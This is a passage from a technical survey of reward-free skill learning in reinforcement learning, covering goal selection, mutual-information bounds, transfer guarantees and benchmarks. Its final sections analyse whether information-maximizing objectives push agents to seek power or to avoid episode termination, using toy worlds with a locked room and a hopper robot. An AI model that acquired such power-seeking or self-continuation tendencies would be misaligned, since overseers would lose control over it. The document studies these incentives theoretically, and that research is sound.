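Choi and colleagues tested adaptive variance in a world where a random wind pushes a point along only one axis. The learned widths were 0.368 for the calm axis and 1.648 for the windy one, so the agent was penalized more for missing the goal along the calm axis. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals along the calm axis faster than an agent with fixed widths. They also tested the linear version with an agent that observed random mixtures of its x and y coordinates. The learned matrix recovered the two underlying directions, up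 to rotation and reflection.

A neural network can also fit the nearly random behaviour of an untrained policy, which makes the reward change erratically from place to place. Choi and colleagues reduced this problem with spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the network's output can change between nearby states. For a point moving in a plane, the discriminator's accuracy rose from 91% to 96% with 20 skills, but fell from 83% to 78% with 50 skills.

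Choi and colleagues also borrowed hindsight experience replay from goal reaching. If an agent aims for room A and ends in room B, the program reuses the episode as a successful attempt to reach B. In skill learning the final state isn't a code, so they sample a code from the discriminator's current prediction, q(z|s), and train the policy as if it had been running that skill. They keep the original code when they train the discriminator, because otherwise they would be training it on its own predictions.

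To measure the results, they feed a target state to the discriminator, run the skill it predicts, and compare the final state with the target. METRA reaches goals in much the same way, without further training. A variant of the measure starts from a skill code and checks whether the discriminator can recover it from the resulting states.

Choi and colleagues ran DIAYN with and without relabelling on three simulated robots, with between 10 and 1,000 skills, and the two measures gave conflicting results. Relabelling improved the recovery of codes in 13 of 15 comparisons. But when the targets came from robots that experts had trained to move at set velocities, relabelling increased the velocity error in 9 of the 15. With 1,000 skills, relabelling made the humanoid's skills much easier to recognize (code recovery rose from 10% to 76%) but worse at producing the movements a user might want (velocity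 error rose from 0.325 to 1.569).

### Which goals to practise

With goals as codes, the reverse form is

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

Learning to reach goals lowers H(G|S), but the mutual information also depends on H(G). If the program always picks room A as the goal, H(G) is zero, so the information is zero even if the agent always succeeds. If the program picks all four rooms equally often and the agent always succeeds, the information is 2 bits. In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier work on goal reaching often neglected H(G).

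Choosing goals evenly is hard when they are camera images, because nobody has a list of the images that the robot could actually see. The program could draw goals from past experience, but a robot that has mostly seen a closed door would then mostly practise leaving it closed. Skew-Fit corrects for this by repeating four steps:

1. Draw goals from a learned model, run the policy, and store the states it reaches.
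2. Estimate how common each stored state is, written q(s).
3. Give each state a weight of q(s)^α, where α is between −1 and 0, so that rare states count for more.
4. Train the goal model on the weighted states.

Suppose 70% of an agent's visits are to room A and 10% are to each of three other rooms. With α = −1, the next goals are spread evenly across the four rooms. With α = −½, room A's share of the goals falls to 47% in the first round, 35% in the second and 30% in the third, provided that the agent reaches the goals it receives. Using −½ is slower but safer when q(s) is inaccurate, because with −1 an error can give a rare state a very large weight.

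Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over the valid states, given unlimited samples and several conditions. One condition is that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as its goals. Without this condition, a policy could ignore every goal and stay in one place. The proof therefore shows how to choose goals for a learning agent, but not that the agent will learn to reach them.

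The experiments trained both parts together. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress in teaching a simulated ant to navigate a labyrinth. With the other ways of choosing goals, the ant mostly stayed near the start. Skew-Fit was also the only method that made a simulated arm pick up a ball much more often as it practiced. Pong and colleagues also trained a real arm to open a door using camera images. With the weighting, the arm sometimes succeeded after three hours and reached a 95% success rate after about five and a half, whereas without it the arm began to open the door only after about five hours.

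### Learning what counts as success

Distance between images is a poor reward, because much of an image may show things that the agent can't control. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele et al., 2018) introduces DISCERN, which learns the reward from the same information bound. DISCERN keeps a store of past observations and draws a goal from it. After the episode, a discriminator uses only the final observation to predict which item in a set was the goal. The other items are decoys from the store.

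The discriminator turns each image into a vector and learns from a contrastive comparison like the one in InfoNCE. The policy's reward is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the final state and the goal, or zero if the similarity is negative. Warde-Farley and colleagues preferred this reward to the log-probability in the bound because it doesn't depend on which decoys were sampled. With this reward, the policy no longer maximizes the bound itself.

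In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. DISCERN learned to move the submarine to its position in the goal image and ignored the fish. The fish's final positions don't depend on the agent's goal, so they can't help the discriminator identify that goal. Agents trained with rewards based on pixel distance, image reconstruction or a different kind of discriminator did not learn to control the submarine reliably.

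DISCERN was less successful when control was difficult. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. No method reached a meaningful share of the goals for a simulated robot arm. In a 3D maze, DISCERN matched the position of the walls and horizon in the goal image without reaching the place shown. Those features were probably enough to tell many goals apart, which would make this another trivial solution.

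### Where the equivalence breaks down

High mutual information doesn't imply that the agent reaches its goals. Suppose an agent in the four-door world goes to room B when its goal is A, to C when its goal is B, to D when its goal is C, and to A when its goal is D. The goal can always be inferred from the room, so the information is 2 bits, but the agent never reaches its goal. A learned discriminator would give this agent the maximum reward, but a fixed one wouldn't, because it ties each goal to its own state.

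Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, exclude such agents by requiring that an agent is at least as good at reaching a goal when it aims for that goal as when it aims for another. They then prove limits in both directions. For N equally likely goals and an average success rate x, the information is at least

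log N − h(x) − (1 − x) log(N − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. With four rooms and a success rate of 70%, the information is between 0.64 and 1.4 bits. It is at the lower end if the agent's errors fall evenly on the other rooms, and higher if they follow a pattern. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time may carry only 0.79 bits, so the more successful of two agents can have less information. At 100% success, both limits are 2 bits.

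These limits hold when success means being at the goal at a set time, with S as the state at that time. They also hold when success means spending a large share of discounted time at the goal, with S drawn from the state occupancy. If the agent only has to reach the goal at some point before a deadline, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove only a lower bound in general, using a new outcome variable that records when the agent first visited each state.

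The definition of success can also change the best policy. In one example, an agent can try to jump across a river, with an 8% chance of success, or cross more slowly by a bridge. Jumping is the only way to succeed if the deadline is too short for the bridge, but the bridge is better if the agent has plenty of time.

Suppose the program sometimes picks a fifth room that has no door, and the agent goes to room A instead. If all five goals are equally likely, the agent's success rate can't exceed 80%. But the room it enters provides 1.92 bits of information about the goal, close to the 2-bit maximum for four reachable rooms. A low success rate may therefore mean that the list includes unreachable goals rather than that the agent lacks control.

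**States that look the same.** If rooms A and B look identical, the agent cannot tell which one a goal image shows. It can match the image every time and still enter the intended room only 75% of the time. The image carries 1.5 bits about the goal instead of 2, and no reward based on the images alone can correct the mistakes.

**Random outcomes.** Levy and colleagues agree that a fixed discriminator can give a tight bound in deterministic environments, but argue that the bound is loose in very random ones, where the best skills may aim for groups of states. Suppose two rooms lie end to end, each a row of ten squares. The agent chooses a position within a room, and chance then decides which room it lands in. The best skills specify only the position, which gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of mutual information.

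If the agent's goals are the 20 squares and its reward is negative squared distance, it minimizes its average error over both rooms. Its best choice is the leftmost position for each of the six leftmost goals and the rightmost position for each of the six rightmost goals. The mutual information falls to 2.77 bits even though the agent has maximized its reward. Here the fixed discriminator gives the wrong behaviour as well as a loose bound.

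A reward for exact hits would avoid this loss, because the agent would match the position and land on the right square half the time. But if the discriminator singles out the reached square and treats all the others alike, the lower bound on mutual information can't exceed 1.2 of the 3.32 bits. Levy and colleagues warn that such penalties could also confine an agent to the predictable parts of its environment. A learned discriminator can reflect that only the position matters, which is one reason for their work on tighter bounds.

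### Exploring with a single goal

Since H(G) is zero when there is only one goal, practising a single goal looks like a bad way to explore. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that it can work very well. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic to tell states that really followed an action from randomly chosen states. With perfect training, the critic's score is

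log p(future state | state, action) − log p(future state),

apart from terms that don't depend on the action. Averaged over the futures that occur, this is the mutual information between the present and the future. The policy doesn't maximize that average. It chooses actions with a high score for its goal, which makes reaching the goal more likely.

Liu and colleagues gave the agent the same difficult goal in every episode, with no reward or demonstrations. A simulated arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg into a hole. It first succeeded after an average of 3,197, 9,329 and 15,895 attempts, respectively, while random actions never succeeded in 600,000. Before succeeding, the arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. Training on the single difficult goal worked better than training on a range of goals, from easy to hard,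 that people had chosen.

The result conflicts with Skew-Fit less than it appears to. The program collected all its data with one goal, but it used that data to train the policy to reach many states, and performance fell when it trained the policy only on the one goal.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) traces the exploration to the critic's representation of states. At first, every state looks similar to the goal. Training makes states on unsuccessful paths look less similar to the goal, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't ruled out. Once the agent finds the goal, states on the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent repeats that path.

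Several experiments support this account. The agent kept exploring when its goal was a random vector that matched no real state. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave one patch of a maze the same representation as the goal, the agent made detours to visit it. A version without neural networks still explored well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It needed about 100 times as many samples when a table of separate similarity scores replaced the vectors. The exploration therefore seems to depend on states sharing a compact representation rather than on variety in the goals. Bastankhah and colleagues have no guarantee of how much experience the method needs.

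*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports that teams of agents with a single shared goal explore in a directed way, and suggests the same explanation. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) improved the performance of contrastive goal reaching by a factor of 2 to 50 by using networks with up to 1,024 layers. Most work in the field had used two to five.

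The hardest task so far is building a tower of eight cubes. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot to do this without rewards, demonstrations or earlier data. Their method represents states as points on a sphere. It applies a learned rotation, to account for journeys that are easier in one direction than the other, and then finds intermediate targets along an arc between the current state and the goal. It also estimates how many intermediate targets each journey needs, and using a fixed number instead made performance much worse. Strong exploration methods that reward novelty or surprise finished no towers in a billion steps.

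## What reward-free training guarantees for later tasks

People train skills without a reward in the hope that the skills will help with later tasks. In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues worked out how far mutual information justifies that hope by treating each policy's state occupancy as a point in space. Their results were negative for the skills themselves and positive for their average.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

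In a world with three states, an occupancy is three numbers that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. The dynamics rule out some points. For example, in the four-door world with γ = 0.9, every policy starts in the hall, so its occupancy there is at least 0.1.

An agent can mix two policies, and some single policy always has the same occupancy as the mixture. Every point on the line between two achievable occupancies is therefore achievable too. The set of achievable occupancies is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, called vertices. Every vertex is the occupancy of some deterministic policy.

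A reward that depends only on the state is also a list of one number per state, and (1 − γ) times the expected return is Σ ρ(s) r(s). Maximizing the return means finding the point of the polytope that is furthest in the direction of r. Some vertex is always among the furthest points, and every vertex is the furthest point for some reward. A set of skills that covered every vertex would therefore contain an optimal policy for every reward of this kind. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such set the vertex discovery problem.

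The four-door world has 32 deterministic policies but only seven vertices, because a policy's choices in rooms it never visits don't affect its occupancy. Four vertices belong to policies that enter a room and stay there. The other three belong to policies that shuttle between the hall and room A, B or C.

### Why maximum information misses most vertices

If a skill's occupancy is not a vertex, it is a mixture of vertices. Replacing the skill with one new skill for each of those vertices would leave the average occupancy over all skills unchanged, and so H(S) too. It would also make states easier to predict from the skill, so H(S|Z) would fall and the mutual information would rise. Skills that maximize mutual information therefore lie at vertices, and each is optimal for some reward.

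Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that training finds at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states, unless the vertices are "concyclic", meaning that more than |S| of them happen to lie at exactly the same divergence from the average occupancy. Any further codes duplicate existing skills. The limit arises because, under the best prior, every skill in use has the same divergence from the average occupancy, which gives one equation per skill. There are |S| unknowns, made up of the |S| − 1 free numbers in the average and the shared divergence. With more than |S| skills, there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no solution.

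The number of vertices can be as high as |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10 skills and up to 1,048,576 vertices. Many worlds have far fewer vertices, including the four-door world, but even there the skills miss some. The four skills that stay in their rooms each diverge from the average by 1.8 bits. The shuttling policies diverge by only 1.77 bits, so the best prior gives them zero probability. If the task then gives a reward of 1 for every step in the hall, shuttling has a return of 5.26, but each learned skill has a return of only 1.

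Including actions in the outcome variable raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but the skills don't necessarily cover more vertices. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' examples, skills covered three of the six vertices with or without actions. Learning one policy for each state-action pair, with a reward for reaching that pair, can also miss vertices.

These results apply to an agent that picks one skill and runs it throughout. A meta-controller that switches between skills may do better, but the information objective doesn't guarantee it. For instance, a meta-controller needs a skill that walks out of room A to shuttle between that room and the hall. The "stay in B" skill might walk out, but it never visits room A during training, so its behaviour there is arbitrary.

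### The average as a starting point

The positive result is about the average occupancy of the skills, which the agent can produce by running a skill drawn from the prior. Suppose the agent starts from an occupancy ρ, learns the reward r, and moves to a new achievable occupancy ρ\*. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost as

(best achievable average reward − average reward under ρ\*) + D(ρ\*‖ρ).

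The part in brackets is the regret, which is the reward the agent still misses. The KL divergence stands for the effort of adapting. An adversary picks the reward after seeing ρ, and the agent then picks ρ\* to keep the cost low. The best starting point follows in four steps:

1. The agent can always move to the best policy's occupancy, ρ⁺. This leaves no regret and costs D(ρ⁺‖ρ), so the cost never has to exceed the largest divergence from ρ to any achievable occupancy.
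2. The adversary can force the agent to pay that much. It takes the achievable occupancy ρ⁺ that diverges most from ρ and sets r(s) = log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s). For any ρ\*, the cost is then at least D(ρ⁺‖ρ) + D(ρ\*‖ρ⁺), and the second term is never negative.
3. The best starting point is therefore the ρ whose largest divergence to an achievable occupancy is smallest.
4. For any set of skills, the average divergence from ρ equals I(S;Z) plus the divergence of the skills' average from ρ. The largest divergence is thus at least I(S;Z), wherever the agent starts. With the most informative skills, no achievable occupancy diverges from their average by more than I(S;Z), since otherwise adding it as a skill would raise the information. Their average therefore attains the minimum.

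The maximum of I(S;Z) equals the minimum over ρ of the largest D(ρ⁺‖ρ). This is the worst-case interpretation of channel capacity, applied to occupancies. In their proof, Eysenbach and colleagues solve for ρ\* without requiring that a policy can achieve it, but the steps above show that the theorem still holds.

Suppose an agent can spend all its time in any one of three states. The most informative skills each stay in a different state, and their average occupancy is 1/3 in each state. Every skill diverges from this average by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If the agent instead started from occupancies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the adversary could choose one of the less common states, raising the divergence to 2 bits.

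### How much the theorem assumes

The cost is the sum of a reward term and an information term, so it depends on the size of the rewards. If the task in the three-state example gives a reward of 1 per step in one state, the cost of starting from the even average is only 0.55 nats. With a reward of 5, it is 1.09 nats, and it approaches the full 1.10 nats (1.585 bits) only as the reward grows without limit. The theorem allows arbitrarily large rewards, but if a designer knows that rewards will be small, the problem is different and the best starting point may be too.

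Restricting rewards to states is a less serious limitation, because the state can include the previous action. However, this turns 10 states and 4 actions into 40 states with a different polytope. A reward for visiting room A before room B requires the state to include some memory of the past.

The analysis also assumes that each skill can have its own policy parameters. Implementations usually share one network among all the skills, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that sharing can leave holes in the polytope of achievable occupancies or split it into separate pieces. The argument that learned skills lie at vertices then fails, because a mixture of two achievable occupancies may not be achievable.

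Exact optimization is the hardest assumption to defend, because the worst case covers every achievable occupancy, including those in states the agent has never visited. If the agent in the three-state example never finds the third state, its average occupancy is 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the divergence to a policy that stays in the third state is infinite. Two skills that each stay in a different known state still give one bit of information, the most possible with two codes, so the agent can maximize information and have no guarantee. Agents trained with DIAYN often stop exploring in this way.

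No practical algorithm performs the adaptation step, which moves directly from one occupancy to another. A real algorithm changes the policy's parameters and must collect experience to find out which states result. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the step is idealized. The theorem also gives no way to convert the divergence into a number of episodes.

The polytope of achievable occupancies also depends on where episodes begin, so the guarantee no longer applies if the robot starts the later task somewhere else. Learned skills can also change with the starting position. When Park and colleagues shifted the agent's starting position in their work on GenDa, the same METRA skill no longer followed a consistent path. The theorem does not cover METRA, however, because METRA rewards distance.

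### Starting from one skill instead

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, object that most practical methods continue training one learned skill instead of starting from the average. In the four-door world, if the best policy moves back and forth between the hall and room A, its divergence is 1.77 bits from the average but only 0.82 bits from the skill that stays in room A. Its divergence from the room B skill is infinite, because that skill never visits room A. Starting from a skill therefore reduces the divergence if the agent picks the right one, but starting from the average avoids the risk of picking the wrong one.

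Yang and colleagues therefore study the worst-case divergence between a task's best occupancy and that of the nearest learned skill. They also drop the condition about concyclic vertices. Several sets of skills can then reach the same maximum information, and some contain skills that are nearly alike. To choose between the sets, they measure how much information a state gives about whether a particular skill is running, and take the lowest value over all the skills. In the four-door world, this measure is 0.73 bits for each of the four skills.

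The paper proves an upper bound on the worst-case divergence and argues that raising the lowest value can reduce it. The argument assumes that all skills are equally important, which the paper justifies for large state spaces and tasks far from the average. This supports preferring well-separated skills, but it doesn't give designers a number they could check before the task is known.

Their other proposal solves the vertex discovery problem in theory. Each new skill maximizes its Wasserstein distance from the nearest mixture of the earlier skills. If the earlier skills don't yet cover every vertex, some vertex lies outside all their mixtures, so each round finds a new one. The four-door world would need seven rounds. However, a world with a million vertices would need a million rounds of exact optimization, which would take too much computation to be practical.

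### Guarantees about data

Another line of theory concerns how much data an agent needs when it does not learn skills. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent first explores for a number of episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must use only the data it has collected to compute a policy whose return is within ε of the best. Each episode lasts H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

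Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, create a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and train policies to collect it.
2. Make these policies act at random once they reach their target, so that the data covers every action.
3. Run policies drawn at random from the whole collection and record what happens.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the record.
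5. When the task arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, the agent can't learn much about that state, but the state also contributes almost nothing to the return. Jin and colleagues prove that the algorithm can ignore such states. Apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the algorithm needs |S|²|A|H⁵/ε² episodes. The guarantee covers any number of rewards at once, even if an adversary designs them.

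Eysenbach and colleagues' example of policies that each aim for one state-action pair helps explain the difference between the two theories. Such policies can miss the optimal behaviour for some rewards when used as a set of skills, but similar policies can collect enough data for every reward, because the agent computes a new policy after it learns the task.

Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that when the dynamics can change from step to step, every reward-free algorithm needs on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes. The best existing algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. If the reward comes from a fairly small class known in advance, |S||A|H³/ε² episodes are enough. The extra factor of |S| arises because the agent must estimate the probability of every possible next state to handle arbitrary rewards, while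 for a single reward it only needs to estimate the next state's average value.

With 10 states, 4 actions, ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 40 million episodes for arbitrary rewards and 4 million for a small class, before constants and logarithms. Because these figures grow with the number of states, they are impractical for a robot with a camera, whose possible images are almost unlimited. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) replaces the number of states with the dimension d of a linear model of the dynamics, and proves that d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough. The result helps only if such a model fits the environment.

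Maximum-entropy exploration offers a weaker guarantee. Jin and colleagues calculate that Hazan and colleagues' policy mixture would also collect suitable data, but the number of episodes would grow with the fifth power of the number of states. Ridel and Cohen suggest maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of visiting each state instead. When a rare state becomes ten times rarer, entropy barely changes, but this sum falls by the same amount however rare the state already was.

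### Computing a policy from the reward

Planning from scratch for each task can be slow. Zero-shot methods do most of the computation during reward-free training, so the agent can turn a new reward into a policy almost immediately.

Successor features are one way to prepare an agent for later tasks without a reward. The agent describes each state by a list of features φ(s) and learns ψ, the expected discounted sum of those features under a policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·φ(s), the policy's value is w·ψ. During training, the agent learns a policy for each possible w. When given a task, it fits w to examples of the reward and runs the matching policy. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this policy is optimal if training succeeded and the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features.

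If the reward isn't a linear combination of the features, the fit loses information. Suppose the four-door world has only two features, one for being in room A or B and one for being in room C or D. If the examples cover the rooms evenly, the fit turns a reward of 1 in room A into a reward of ½ in both A and B. The agent may then go to room B and get no reward.

Mutual information can help choose the features. VISR, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same vector z as both the skill code and the reward weights, and learns features that reveal which z is running. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that, up to a difference in how VISR scales its codes and features, it maximizes the expected return on a new task if each state's reward is independent random noise. This result links mutual information to later performance more directly than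 the theorem about the average occupancy does, because it concerns the policies the agent runs. But it describes average performance, and real tasks rarely give neighbouring states unrelated rewards.

Ollivier also shows that when several tasks share a code, the best policy for that code is the one that is optimal for their average reward. If a reward in room A and an equal reward in room B share a code, always going to A is optimal, even though it fails completely on the task with the reward in B.

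Forward-backward representations don't need features chosen in advance. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks, F and B, to approximate how often each policy will visit each state in the future:

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) μ(s′).

Here M is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy z, and μ is the distribution of states in the training data. Multiplying M by the reward and summing over s′ gives the action's value, F(s,a,z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data. Given a reward, the agent computes z_r and picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z_r)·z_r. If training is perfect, this policy is optimal for any reward.

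*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines that condition. When rewards depend on state-action pairs, an exact representation needs at least |S| × |A| dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 numbers, so the code can list the reward for every pair. These 40 numbers can select any of a million vertices because the network F computes a policy for each code instead of storing a short list of skills. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. With continuous states, an exact representation would need infinitely many dimensions.

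Training may not converge either, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. Zheng and colleagues tried the method in a world with three states and three actions, and it hadn't converged to an exact solution after 100,000 training steps. Whether it ever converges remains an open question.

The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns only the future visits of the policy that collected the data. It then picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. In the three-state world, its errors fell below one in a million within 40,000 steps. However, it improves on the old policy only once, so it can miss a plan that requires several changes in a row.

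### Transfer on benchmarks

The 2021 Unsupervised RL Benchmark (URLB) usually continues training a single skill, so it is closer to the adaptation that Yang and colleagues study than to the one in the minimax theorem. *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* still compares p(s,z) with p(s)p(z) but measures the difference in another way, and it reports better results than earlier exploration methods on URLB's state-based tasks. URLB can't test a guarantee about every possible reward, however, because it has only 12 tasks, chosen by people, for three robots.

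More recent benchmarks test zero-shot methods, which receive a reward and must act without further training. Zheng and colleagues tested seven such methods, all trained on existing datasets, on 10 domains with four or five tasks each. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
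| Half-cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Arm with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 (HILP) |
| Arm moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Arm with several objects, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

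The original forward-backward method (FB) has a guarantee for every reward but came first in none of the ten domains. One-step FB lacks that guarantee but beat the original in eight of them. ICVF and HILP, which explicitly learn a measure of distance to goals, had the best results on the four goal-reaching domains without images. A guarantee that assumes perfect training is therefore a poor guide to which method will transfer best.

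Zheng and colleagues were testing their own method, but they also reimplemented the others because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. None of the compared methods learns skills by maximizing mutual information, so the comparison can't show whether such skills transfer better or worse.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features by predicting the next state in a compact representation, with a penalty that keeps the features from becoming alike. These features are competitive with those from more complex methods that estimate future state visits.

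None of these methods can make up for missing experience. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the quality of a forward-backward representation depends on how well the training data covers the environment. Benchmarks with ready-made datasets don't test data collection, but an agent that learns skills from scratch has to collect its own data.

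## Whether these objectives make agents seek power

Money, tools and freedom of movement help with many tasks, so an agent that trains to reach many outcomes might also learn to acquire them. An argument for this conclusion needs four premises:

1. To raise the mutual information between skills and outcomes, an agent needs more outcomes that an observer can tell apart.
2. Resources and freedom of movement bring more such outcomes within reach.
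3. Training rewards early choices for the options they leave open later.
4. The agent keeps the resulting tendency after training.

How well these premises hold depends partly on whether the agent is learning to use the control it already has or is rewarded for moving to states with high empowerment.

### More outcomes, up to a point

The number of outcomes an agent can reach limits the mutual information between its skills and those outcomes, but so does having a fixed number of skills. Once each skill leads to a different outcome, even if that outcome is only a pose, being able to reach more outcomes doesn't increase the mutual information.

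The premise fits better when the number of skills can grow into the thousands, as in Levy and colleagues' experiments. Even then, each additional outcome adds less than the one before. Going from 1,000 equally likely outcomes to 2,000 adds 1 bit, as much as going from two to four. METRA removes the ceiling, but it rewards distance instead of options, so it could send an agent to the end of a long road with no other exits.

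### Options that give no influence

Some evidence suggests that movable objects act as a resource for the agent. In the block world that Gregor and colleagues used to test variational intrinsic control, about half of the agent's information came from moving the blocks. But a resource matters only if it changes the outcome variable. For example, if the discriminator receives only the agent's position, money is useful only if it lets the agent reach new positions.

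An agent can also have many distinguishable outcomes available in a place where it has no influence on anything else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between states, but all it does in them is count sheep. Thorstad uses this example against theorems about agents that maximize an ordinary reward, but it is an even stronger objection to the link between information and power.

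Suppose room D in the four-door world contains a dial with 16 positions, which the agent can set to any position in one step. The door still locks behind the agent. After two steps from the hall, the agent can be in the hall, in room A, B or C, or in room D with the dial in any position. The most informative skills reach these 20 outcomes equally often, so the agent locks itself in room D in 80% of its episodes. An agent that seeks empowerment also goes there, because its one-step empowerment is 4 bits beside the dial and only 2 bits in the hall. Both agents have more options in room D, but they can no longer affect the rest of the building.

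Thorstad considers the reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them alike. That may be true of an agent with ordinary goals, but an objective that counts distinguishable outcomes gives each position of the dial the same weight as a whole room.

### The locked door

Without the dial, a one-step skill learner with resets needs the locked room behind door D as its fourth outcome, while an agent that seeks empowerment avoids that room.

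A third agent lies between them. It learns one-step skills but never resets, and its reward includes the information from all its later skills, each discounted by a further factor of γ. Let V(s) be the highest total it can get from state s, in bits. In this deterministic world, the information from a one-step skill is the entropy of the next state, and the best totals satisfy

V(D) = 0,

V(A) = log₂(2^(γV(A)) + 2^(γV(hall))),

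V(hall) = log₂(3 × 2^(γV(A)) + 1).

Rooms A, B and C have the same value. On each visit to the hall, the best agent enters room D with probability 1/(3 × 2^(γV(A)) + 1). The table compares this agent with the others.

| What the agent maximizes | Share of choices in the hall that lead to room D |
|---|---|
| Information about the final state, one-step skills, with resets | 25% |
| Information about the final state, two-step skills, with resets | 20% |
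| Information about every visited state, γ = 0.9, with resets | 25% |
| Information from this and all later one-step skills, γ = 0.5, no resets | 13% |
| Information from this and all later one-step skills, γ = 0.9, no resets | 0.02% |
| Empowerment of the states it visits | 0% |

With resets, the agent returns to the hall whatever it does, so being locked in doesn't lower the objective. Scoring every visited state doesn't change this, because an agent that sits in room D is as easy to recognize as one in room A. Longer skills make other outcomes available, which reduces room D's share. In a building with 1,000 other reachable rooms, leaving out a locked one would lower the objective by only 0.0014 bits, and an imperfectly trained agent might never learn to include it.

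Removing the resets isn't enough to make an agent cautious. In variational intrinsic control, the next skill can start where the last one ended, but the update after each skill uses only that skill's own reward, so the lower reward the agent gets once it is locked in doesn't make it less likely to choose door D. With one-step skills, it would lock itself in on average on its fourth visit to the hall and spend the rest of training in a room where it has nothing to learn.

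A lock can even make a room more attractive. Suppose a draught blows the agent out of room A, B or C back into the hall one time in five, just before the program records the final state. Room D is shut, so an agent there always stays. With the best skill prior, the share of episodes ending in room D then rises from 25% to 29%, because room D is the most reliable destination.

Training therefore does not reward agents for keeping options open in the standard set-up of DIAYN and DADS, which resets the agent after every episode. Training does reward this when the reward for a choice includes the control the agent has afterwards.

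### Why the hopper stays upright

DIAYN gives one robot, the hopper, a reason to survive, but the reason has little to do with options. DIAYN's reward includes a constant 3.91 nats per step with 50 skills, and the episode ends when the hopper falls, so the hopper collects more of this constant the longer it stays upright.

If the discriminator gives the true skill a probability of 0.5 at every step, the reward is 3.22 nats per step. Without discounting, a hopper that stays up for 1,000 steps earns 3,219 nats, while one that falls after 100 steps earns 322. If the program leaves out the constant, the reward is −0.69 nats per step, and the totals become −693 and −69. The hopper would then do best to fall at once. Leaving out the constant doesn't change the mutual information for a given behaviour, so the incentive to survive comes from the constant.

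Eysenbach and colleagues justify the constant by imagining that an episode never ends. When the robot falls, it enters a state where all its sensors are broken and the discriminator can only guess. A guess among 50 skills has a log-probability of −3.91 nats, so adding the constant makes the reward in this state zero. They also note that a designer can drop the constant in environments where the agent should finish quickly, such as the car that has to escape from a valley.

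If the discriminator gives the true skill a probability of only 0.01, the reward is −0.69 nats per step even with the constant, and the agent can stop the loss by falling, which ends the episode. The hopper did fall over immediately in some of its learned skills. When episodes have a fixed length, the constant has no effect on behaviour, and a robot that lies on its back can earn as much as one that runs.

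The hopper stops receiving reward when it falls, but in the locked-room case, the skill that leads to room D keeps receiving reward there. So an agent can learn to avoid termination and still choose to give up all its options.

### What the power-seeking theorems cover

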